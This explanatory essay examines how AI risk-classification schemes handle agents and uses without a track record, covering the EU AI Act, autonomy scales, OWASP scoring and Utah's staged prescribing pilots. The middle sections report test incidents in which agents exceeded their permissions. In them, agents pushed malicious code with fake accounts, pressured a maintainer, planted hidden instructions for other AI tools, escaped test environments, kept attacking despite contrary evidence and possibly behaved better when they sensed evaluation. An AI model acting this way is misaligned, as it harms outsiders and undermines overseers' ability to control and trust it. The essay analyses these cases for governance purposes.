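Missing facts mattered most for the chatbots, whose long-term effects on teenagers were unknown in 2022. They do not fully explain any of the four misses, because the arithmetic behind Robodebt, the Dutch repayment rules, Character.AI's age limit and the many uses of GPT-3 were all known at the time. The criteria were also partly at fault, because they left it unclear whether to rate a chatbot's typical harm or its worst, and they could overrate covert persuasion by ignoring how rarely it reaches anyone.

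Because these are famous failures, the counts are not an estimate of how often each kind of error occurs.

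## What do the criteria miss in AI agents?

GPT-3 had no single purpose to classify, but it only produced text. An AI agent built on such a model also acts, and its user gives it a new purpose with each task. Two examples are OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, personal agents that became available to the public in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects.

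Suppose a café owner gives her personal agent 40 CVs and asks which five people to interview. Choosing whom to interview is on the EU's high-risk list, but the provider had to decide on the agent's risk tier before selling it to her, and nobody reviews that decision when she uploads the CVs.

### How the EU's draft guidelines treat agents

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the café owner's agent was already high-risk if its provider sold it for general use without consistently ruling out uses such as hiring. The law firm DLA Piper reads this as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed systems (*EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems*, 2026). If the provider did rule out hiring and the café owner used the agent for it anyway, she could take on the provider's legal duties, which she is unlikely to carry out if she has never heard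 of the AI Act.

In the draft, the European Commission also explicitly extends its rule on split-up tools to agents. An agent's linked actions count as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, another law firm, welcomed this because it stops companies from splitting up an agent to avoid the rules.

But the rule applies only if the purpose is on the list. A shopping agent that pays the wrong person and empties its owner's bank account has also done harm through linked actions, but personal shopping is not a listed use. Even easily foreseen misuse does not bring an agent onto the list, because the Act defines misuse as use outside the intended purpose.

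A narrowly marketed agent can also stay out of the high-risk tier even if it is as dangerous as a general assistant. Suppose a company gives its agent the same model and access to email and payment cards as a general assistant, but advertises it for travel and clearly excludes all other uses. That agent would not be in the high-risk tier, although a mistake with the owner's card would cost just as much.

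### The July 2026 test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and an OpenAI model took the other two in a single run.

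Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. In October, AISI (2026) said that no real-world harm had resulted, although the agent had acted against the project's interests and only the maintainer's caution had kept the code out.

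The institute's stated purpose was to measure a model's skills in a simulated network, which would have given an assessor little hint of this. The exercise involved no decisions about anyone, and staff could reset the network afterwards.

The danger came mainly from how the test was set up. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The test was therefore a risky use of AI, even though its aim was to make AI safer.

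It does not show how often agents do such things in ordinary use. AISI stressed that the events were few and the conditions unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### Access changes the risk

An agent's risk depends on what it can reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, built by an outside partner, in which Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The right configuration would have kept the models from reaching those systems, even with the same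 purpose, model and instructions.

These cases also show that the facts can be hard to establish. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. An assessor who relied on the test's documentation would have recorded that the model had no internet access.

The owner of a personal agent decides which accounts to connect and may add another at any time. The permissions also interact. Many websites let people reset a password by email, so an agent that can read its owner's mail may be able to enter accounts she never connected. An assessor who rates email access and bank access separately could miss this.

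### Harmless steps and irreversible ones

Steps can combine in the same way. Opening an account on a code-sharing site is harmless, and so is posting a comment asking someone to approve a change. In July, the agent took steps like these under several invented identities to get malicious code accepted. Shang and colleagues' measure of harm intensity covers only an action's direct output, so a polite comment would score close to zero. To see the harm, an assessor has to look at the whole sequence, including which accounts belong to the same agent.

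Reversibility is easier to judge for each action than for a whole use. While planning a trip, an agent might draft an email that its owner can delete, reserve a room that she can cancel until Friday, and buy a nonrefundable ticket. An average rating for the whole use would obscure the risk of buying the ticket. But if the assessor rates the use by its worst action, almost every agent with a payment card gets the highest risk score, and the criterion no longer distinguishes cautious agents from reckless ones.

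The July test left both kinds of trace. AISI and GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, removed what the agent had left there, but they could not undo the messages people had already read.

### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks also turn small error rates into large ones. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and each step has an independent 0.2% chance of an irreversible error, such as sending a payment to the wrong person. The chance that the agent finishes without any such error is 0.998 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one error is the rest:

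1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%

| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one irreversible error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 33% |

An owner who gave her agent one 50-step task a day would have about a 95% chance of at least one irreversible error within 30 days. To keep the chance below 1% per task, the provider would have to cut the error rate to about 0.02% per step, a tenth of the original figure. The provider could also reduce the number of steps that can do lasting damage. With only five such steps out of 50, the chance per task would be about 1% even at the original error rate. An assessor therefore needs to know how many steps a task takes and how many of them are irreversible, but most schemes don't require either number.

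The calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. Real agents probably break this assumption, because each step builds on what the agent concluded earlier. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI, found that Mythos 5 often stated, wrongly, that the maintainer was simulated. When it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, for example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. An agent that has drawn a conclusion like this may keep acting on it in later steps.

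Suppose that an agent misunderstands one task in 100, and that each step has a 20% chance of an irreversible error in those tasks and no chance in the others. The average is still 0.2% per step, but now only about 1% of tasks go wrong instead of 9.5%, with about ten errors in each. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, one for every ten tasks, so an assessor cannot tell from an average error rate whether to expect frequent small accidents or a rare disaster.

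Evidence that arrives later may not stop the agent either. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

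The 0.2% may also be too low if it comes from short tests. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An assessor who only questioned these models would have been reassured.

### Settings and updates

An agent's autonomy is often a setting that the user can change. The café owner might approve every purchase at first, then tell the agent to stop asking after 30 correct orders of milk and coffee. The product and its purpose have not changed, and the provider's documentation still describes an agent that asks first. Shang and colleagues' tests of what happens without human review suggest that this choice could matter more than anything else in the file.

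Human approval does not affect whether an AI system is on the EU's high-risk list, so an unlisted agent stays unlisted even if someone switches its approvals off.

A model update can make an agent's old risk rating wrong even if its settings and purpose stay the same. AISI had judged that the danger of giving agents internet access was acceptable with earlier models, but it later admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

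Updates can also reduce the risk. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never attacked in the replays, although several earlier ones often did. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the newer model notices more often that it might be under evaluation. If so, it could behave worse in real use than the test suggests, and an assessor who repeats last year's test on this year's model may record a fall in risk that did not happen.

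The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but only for systems already in the high-risk tier. A travel assistant outside that tier could get a much more capable model and remain outside it.

### Many copies of the same agent

Copies of one AI agent may all make the same mistake at the same time, while human assistants make different mistakes on different days. According to the news outlet CNA, Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. Suppose an update to an agent with that many users made it swap the day and the month in one of every 1,000 flight bookings. If a tenth of the users booked a flight that week, 1,000 of them would get the wrong date.

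A 0.1% chance that an agent books a flight for the wrong date is tolerable to any single owner, but the airline's staff would face all the complaints together. Banks would too if the error concerned transfers instead of flights. Judging the risk one owner at a time misses this, and the rating agencies made a similar mistake with mortgage defaults.

Buying agents from several companies would help less than it seems. The six models that often attacked in the replays came from two competing companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The models may share weaknesses because the companies train them in similar ways, though the study did not examine the cause.

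Agents also affect one another. During the July test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. According to AISI, later agents found and used these. The runs were supposed to be separate, so an assessor who judged each one alone would have missed that one agent's misconduct could make the next agent's easier. The first agent also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. A coding tool that is safe when only its owner instructs it may be unsafe once other agents can write text that it reads.

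### People who are not users

The software maintainer was not AISI's user and had no other relationship with it. Nobody was making a decision about the maintainer either, so the usual questions about vulnerability do not obviously apply. The AI Act's factors on dependence and unequal power mostly concern people who rely on an AI system's outcome or on the organisation that uses it.

The scale criterion also misses people affected by an agent if the assessor counts only users. Suppose a user tells her agent to find a flat, and it books viewings with 60 landlords because booking is free. She rents the first flat she sees, and the other 59 landlords wait for someone who never comes. The assessor would count one satisfied user and leave out the landlords. Unlike the user, the landlords had no chance to accept or refuse the agent's terms, cannot change its settings, and may not know that they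 are dealing with software.

Existing criteria can cover the people an AI agent might bother, provided the assessor counts everyone the agent can contact. For an agent with an email account, that is practically everyone who has an email address, so the count is useful only if the assessor can also estimate how many of them the agent is likely to bother.

### Does the EU's research exemption cover testing?

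The AI Act exempts research, testing and development activity before a system goes on the market or into service. There is now a dispute over whether this exemption covers tests that reach outsiders. It concerns tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran themselves, not the one at AISI, which is part of the British government.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes two incidents that the European Commission is looking into. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing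 the companies' replies.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has gone into service (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they become enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

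Scannell's argument follows the structure of the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moments when a company sells a system or puts it into service. An agent that breaks out of a test has been neither sold nor put into service. The Commission can reply that developers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, starting with its first large training run. If those duties began only when the model was sold, a developer could ignore the most dangerous stage.

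*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory, such as trying out a diagnostic tool in a hospital. A test that was meant to stay in a simulation but reached the internet by mistake does not fit that description well. AISI's test is harder to classify, because the network was simulated but the internet connection was deliberate.

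The exemption's wording favours Scannell, at least on whether testing alone brings a system under the Act. The Commission's position makes more sense as policy, because outsiders suffer the same harm whether the agent that hacks them is a product or an experiment. Soares reports that Google's Gemini also accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

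Even if the Commission wins, it would be enforcing rules on the developers of powerful models. The high-risk list would still have no entry that covers testing an agent's hacking skills. Nobody would have to rate such a test's severity, reversibility or autonomy before starting it.

### Is it enough to judge each deployment?

One reply is that the criteria are fine but assessors have been applying them to the wrong thing. They should classify each deployment, meaning a specific model with specific accounts and approval settings, working for a specific owner, rather than "a personal agent" in general. DLA Piper argues similarly that the purpose of a multi-purpose tool is defined by whoever decides on its specific use. Severity, scale, reversibility, vulnerability and autonomy would then cover most of the facts that a general product description leaves out.

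The reply works well when a company gives an agent a fixed job. Suppose a bank uses one to refund disputed card payments. The agent can read the payment record and send at most €200 to the customer's own account, and staff approve anything larger. The bank knows the model version, the number of customers and the share of refunds it can recover. An assessor could use these facts to rate this use on all five criteria, and would have a clear reason to repeat the assessment if the bank raised the limit to €5,000.

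It also does fairly well on the July test. AISI knew which models it was running, that the internet connection was on, and that the filters were off. An assessor with those facts could have rated autonomy as very high and recognised that the agents could reach almost anyone online. AISI would have needed to redo the assessment for the latest models, but not to add a criterion.

The four tests that Anthropic described are a harder case because an assessment of each deployment would have started from the false belief that the models had no internet access. Even a sound method would then have given the wrong answer. The assessor would have had to test the connection rather than rely on a description of it.

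The reply is weakest for personal agents. If an owner can connect any combination of ten services and choose one of three approval settings, she has 3,072 possible deployments and can switch between them in seconds. Nobody is in a good position to assess them. Only the owner knows what she will ask for tomorrow, but she has no training in risk assessment, and even professionals often disagreed about the tier of a system with a single stated purpose. The AI Act also does not impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

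The provider could feasibly assess the most dangerous combination that its settings allow. But this would put a careful owner's agent in the same tier as a reckless owner's, along with most agents that have email and a payment card. A regulator with a few dozen staff would still have to choose which of them to scrutinize.

Judging deployments separately also misses what they have in common. Each of 10 million owners could correctly report that her agent is unlikely to book the wrong flight date and that the airline would probably fix the mistake, but none of those reports would show that all 10 million agents had received the same update that morning. Separate reviews also miss the risk from agents that find and reuse each other's accounts, because that risk comes from interactions between deployments and no single owner is responsible for it.

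## How can a scheme handle agents and other uses without a track record?

A personal agent has no single purpose, and assessors have no accident figures for it. Researchers, governments and companies have proposed several ways to handle this. An assessor could classify the agent by its properties, by what it can access, or by the model it runs on. A regulator could also let a new use start under close review and relax the review as evidence comes in.

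### Profiles of agents

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is how much it does without direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people. Goal complexity runs from one simple aim to aims the agent sets for itself, and generality runs from a single task to all the mental tasks people do.

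The efficacy rating comes from a small matrix. "Mediated" means that a person has to carry out whatever the AI system suggests.

| Power to cause change | Simulated setting | Mediated setting | Physical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only observe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled four systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, both got a 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo got a 1 for both efficacy and generality, while Claude got a 3 for each. An assessor who looked only at autonomy would have treated them alike.

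A personal agent fits the matrix badly. When it pays a bill, no person carries out the payment, so the setting is not really mediated, but the agent doesn't touch a physical object either. Two careful assessors could therefore rate it differently. The matrix also relies on the assessor knowing the setting. In the four tests Anthropic described, an assessor would have written "simulated", which caps efficacy at 3, even though the models were on the open internet.

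The profile keeps the four ratings separate, which avoids unsound arithmetic, but an office must still decide which profiles deserve scrutiny. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest how to oversee some kinds of agents, such as periodic review for those with little autonomy and continuous monitoring for highly autonomous ones. They rated the four systems themselves, so their examples don't show whether other assessors would agree.

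### Levels based on the user's role

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy by what is left for the user to do. The last column applies their levels to a personal agent.

| Level | User's role | Booking a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner plans the trip and asks the agent to compare two fares |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the search, and the owner can take over at any point |
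| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks about the owner's preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything but asks before it pays |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books, and the owner can only watch or switch it off |

Autonomy on this scale is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is or what tools it has.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working agent, with evidence that it never exceeds a certain level of autonomy. The body would test the agent and certify that level for a particular model, set of tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, so connecting the agent to an owner's bank account would require a renewal. But an agent with thousands of possible combinations of accounts and settings could not get a new certificate for each, so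 the body would probably have to certify the most permissive combination.

Feng and colleagues proposed finding an agent's autonomy level by first running it on a set of tasks without help, then letting a user do a little more in each round until the agent succeeded often enough. They sketched this test but did not run it. One drawback is that an unreliable agent needs more help to succeed, so the test could give it a lower autonomy level than a reliable agent, even if the unreliable one never asks anyone before spending money.

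Levels 4 and 5 may also differ less in practice than on paper, because an owner who approves every request without reading it is in effect an observer. Feng and colleagues recognise this problem and leave it open.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for themselves, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several competing scales, including one in which "consultant" is the AI system's role at level 2, rather than the user's role at level 3 as in Feng and colleagues' scale. A file marked only "level 3, consultant" could therefore confuse an assessor trained on a different scale.

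### Limiting access and actions

In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for organisations that use agents, and it issued an update in May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), it has four parts:

- Assess the risks and set bounds on them before starting.
- Make people meaningfully accountable.
- Put technical controls and processes in place.
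- Enable users to act responsibly.

For the café owner's agent, the first part could mean letting it read her email but not send any, and spend at most €50 a week. Setting such limits reduces the risk as well as measuring it, and it works even if nobody can list everything the agent might do. But compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes, and the framework is for organisations, not people who run an agent at home.

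OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a more numerical approach. Its scoring system starts with the ordinary CVSS severity score of a security flaw, from 0 to 10, and raises it according to ten features of the agent, such as whether it can change its own code. The features add up to a factor sum between 0 and 10. Spektion, a security company, sets out the calculation:

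uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

In Spektion's example, a flaw has a base score of 6.0 and the agent has a factor sum of 7. The threat multiplier is 0.97 because someone has demonstrated an attack, and the mitigation factor is 0.83 because partial protection is in place. The uplift is 2.7 and the final score is 7.2.

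Suppose a personal agent has a flaw with a base score of 5.0, the same threat multiplier and no mitigation. If new permissions raise the factor sum from 4 to 7, the score rises from 6.9 to 8.4. The same flaw is more dangerous in a more powerful agent, and the formula reflects this.

At the top of the scale, though, the formula barely distinguishes minor flaws from serious ones. With a factor sum of 10, a base score of 2 becomes 9.8 and a base score of 8 becomes 9.9. The ten features are also rated on an ordinal scale, which OWASP's own document notes as a caveat. The base score adds noise, since security analysts often rate the same flaw differently on different days. And the formula has no obvious starting point when an agent without any security flaw buys the wrong ticket.

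In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He wrote that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He wanted the controls on what a model can reach to be outside the model, where it cannot change them. He also wanted tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, audits that don't depend on the model under review, and a way for an authorised person to stop a model mid-task.

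For a personal agent, this would mean the bank enforces the spending limit. If the agent misunderstands its instructions or someone tricks it, the bank still refuses any payment over the limit. An assessor could then rate the agent by the limits that hold when it misbehaves, which are easier to check than its goals.

Outside controls can fail too, as the configuration mistake in Anthropic's tests showed. An emergency stop helps only if somebody is watching, and an agent can send 60 emails before its owner finishes reading the first. Nadella also recommended using several models to check one another, but AISI replayed the July attack and found similar misconduct in models from two competing companies. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a product for controlling agents, though the basic idea of limiting an insider's access is much older than AI.

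### Classifying the model

The EU classifies some models as well as uses, mainly by its "systemic risk" threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

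6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

When the Commission decides whether to designate a model below the threshold, Annex XIII of the Act tells it to consider seven things:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used for training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- results on tests of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
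- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties don't depend on a stated purpose, so they cover a model behind a companion chatbot or a personal agent even if that use is not on the high-risk list. They also fall on the company that can retrain the model. If 10 million personal agents share a fault, it is far more practical for the developer to find it once than for each owner to notice it.

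But the model's tier doesn't show what a particular agent can do. A model well below the threshold could still empty a bank account if somebody gave it the password. Most leading models in 2026 are probably far above the threshold, so the tier doesn't help an office choose among them either. Classifying by model can catch dangers common to many uses, but an assessor still has to look at access and purpose to judge any one use.

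### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. The second stage covers 500 patients, and the software issues prescriptions itself while a doctor reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, a doctor checks a sample each week.

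The pilot also limits the harm the software can do. The software can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from offering services outside its approved plan, requires all parties to sign any change to that plan, and forbids terms of service that exclude liability for physical harm. It also specifies that the state is not endorsing the product.

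Utah's approach lets people use a product while evidence about it is still limited. However, Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. The software may still need federal approval if it is a medical device.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its software's recommendations in real cases. That may be good for acne, where two doctors could reasonably choose different creams, but an agreement rate doesn't show how serious the disagreements were. For a different pilot, in which a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would still have about a 13% chance of meeting the first standard by luck.

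### What 100 or 500 cases can show

Suppose the first 100 patients come to no serious harm. If each patient has the same independent chance *p* of serious harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

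| Cases without serious harm | Rate still compatible with the data |
|---|---|
| 100 | up to about 3% |
| 500 | up to about 0.6% |
| 3,000 | up to about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | up to about 0.01% |

The true rate may be far lower, but the data can't show that. If one patient in 1,000 suffered serious harm, there would still be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 did. At that rate, a service with a million patients would seriously harm about 1,000 of them. So 500 patients without serious harm is reassuring evidence about common problems but weak evidence about rare disasters.

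The upper limit is higher for smaller groups. If only 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin, and none of them comes to serious harm, the true rate for that group could still be as high as about 6%. This matters for software that relies partly on photographs of faces.

The first 100 cases test the doctor as well as the software, because the doctor can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. A better measure for that stage is how many prescriptions the doctor changed and what would have happened without those changes. In the last stage, sampling finds common errors well but often misses rare ones. In an earlier Utah pilot for renewing common medicines, doctors were to check about 10% of prescriptions after the initial phase, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If three prescriptions in a month were dangerous, a 10% sample would have a 27% chance of including any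 of them.

A personal agent's owner could use the same approach by approving each of its first 100 payments, reviewing the next 500 in daily batches, and then checking a few each week. But the calculation assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. A hundred correct milk orders are almost no evidence that the agent will handle its first international transfer correctly. The owner would have to start again for each kind of action, and perhaps always approve the ones she couldn't undo.

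The provider could pool records from millions of owners and reach 30,000 payments within hours. However, those payments would not be independent cases, because the agents run on the same model and one update could change them all. Some models may also behave better when they detect a test, so results gathered under close review may not hold once the review loosens.

### When should a use be classified again?

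Even good evidence about an agent applies only to the version and setting it came from. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, because new tools, changes to the model and rapid growth can all alter an agent's profile. A scheme could list the events that require a new classification.

| Event | Why the old tier may be wrong | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
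| New tool or account | The agent can do things nobody has rated | The provider, from its own logs |
| Model update | The agent may behave differently in the same situation | The model's developer |
| Growth in users | The same mistake now reaches more people | The provider |
| Serious incident | A harm is possible, or more likely than the assessor thought | The people affected |

Growth is the easiest of these to measure. A rule might require a new assessment each time the number of users rises tenfold, which would mean only four assessments as a use grows from 1,000 users to 10 million. An annual review could be far too slow, since Meta's agent reached 10 million accounts in about six weeks. The old US chemicals law had no general rule of this kind, so the use of a chemical could grow far beyond the company's forecast without another review.

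Model updates are harder, because providers release them too often for a full review each time to be practical. A provider could run the same short set of tests on every version and send an update for review only if the results changed. It should compare each version with the last one an assessor approved. If it compared each version only with the one before, ten small changes could add up to a very different agent without triggering a review.

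A rule based on incidents gives companies a reason not to report them, since a report could move their product to a higher tier. Legion has to send Utah monthly figures on complaints and harm to patients, but it collects those figures itself. A regulator could also accept reports from patients, or from people such as the software maintainer in the July test, and punish hiding an incident more heavily than the incident itself.

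The same events should be able to move a use to a lower tier. If an owner disconnects her bank account, or 30,000 prescriptions produce no serious harm, the old tier may be too strict. If uses could not move down, classifications would tend to get stricter over time, as those of illegal drugs have.

### Does this penalise useful new products?

Treating a lack of evidence as a risk has drawbacks. About one in three Americans live in areas with too little health care, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, and some of them may go untreated if regulators delay software that works. New products also have to compete with old ones that nobody reviewed, as new chemicals did under the 1976 US law.

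Staged scrutiny answers part of this objection, because people can use the product from the first day. It can also take little time. If a doctor needs five minutes to review each prescription, reviewing 100 takes about eight hours and reviewing 500 takes about 42. Staged scrutiny would be harder for a company developing a personal agent, because owners would do most of the reviewing, and they bought the agent to save time.

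The fairest comparison is with whatever the new product replaces. If doctors prescribe the wrong treatment in 1% of cases, software that does so in 0.5% would make patients safer. But by the rule of three, it takes about 300 cases without a serious error to show that the software's rate of such errors is below 1%, so an early claim that it is safer than a doctor may be premature.

The objection is strongest against schemes that count novelty itself as a risk. Klinke and Renn first asked whether anyone knows anything about a risk, not how new the product is. PFOA was in use for decades before regulators understood it, whereas a new spam filter may be well understood at launch. A scheme could therefore base the length of the early stages on the evidence still missing and the worst harm the use could do. A company with good results from another state might then skip the first 100 cases, and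 an app that can do no real harm might not need staged review at all.
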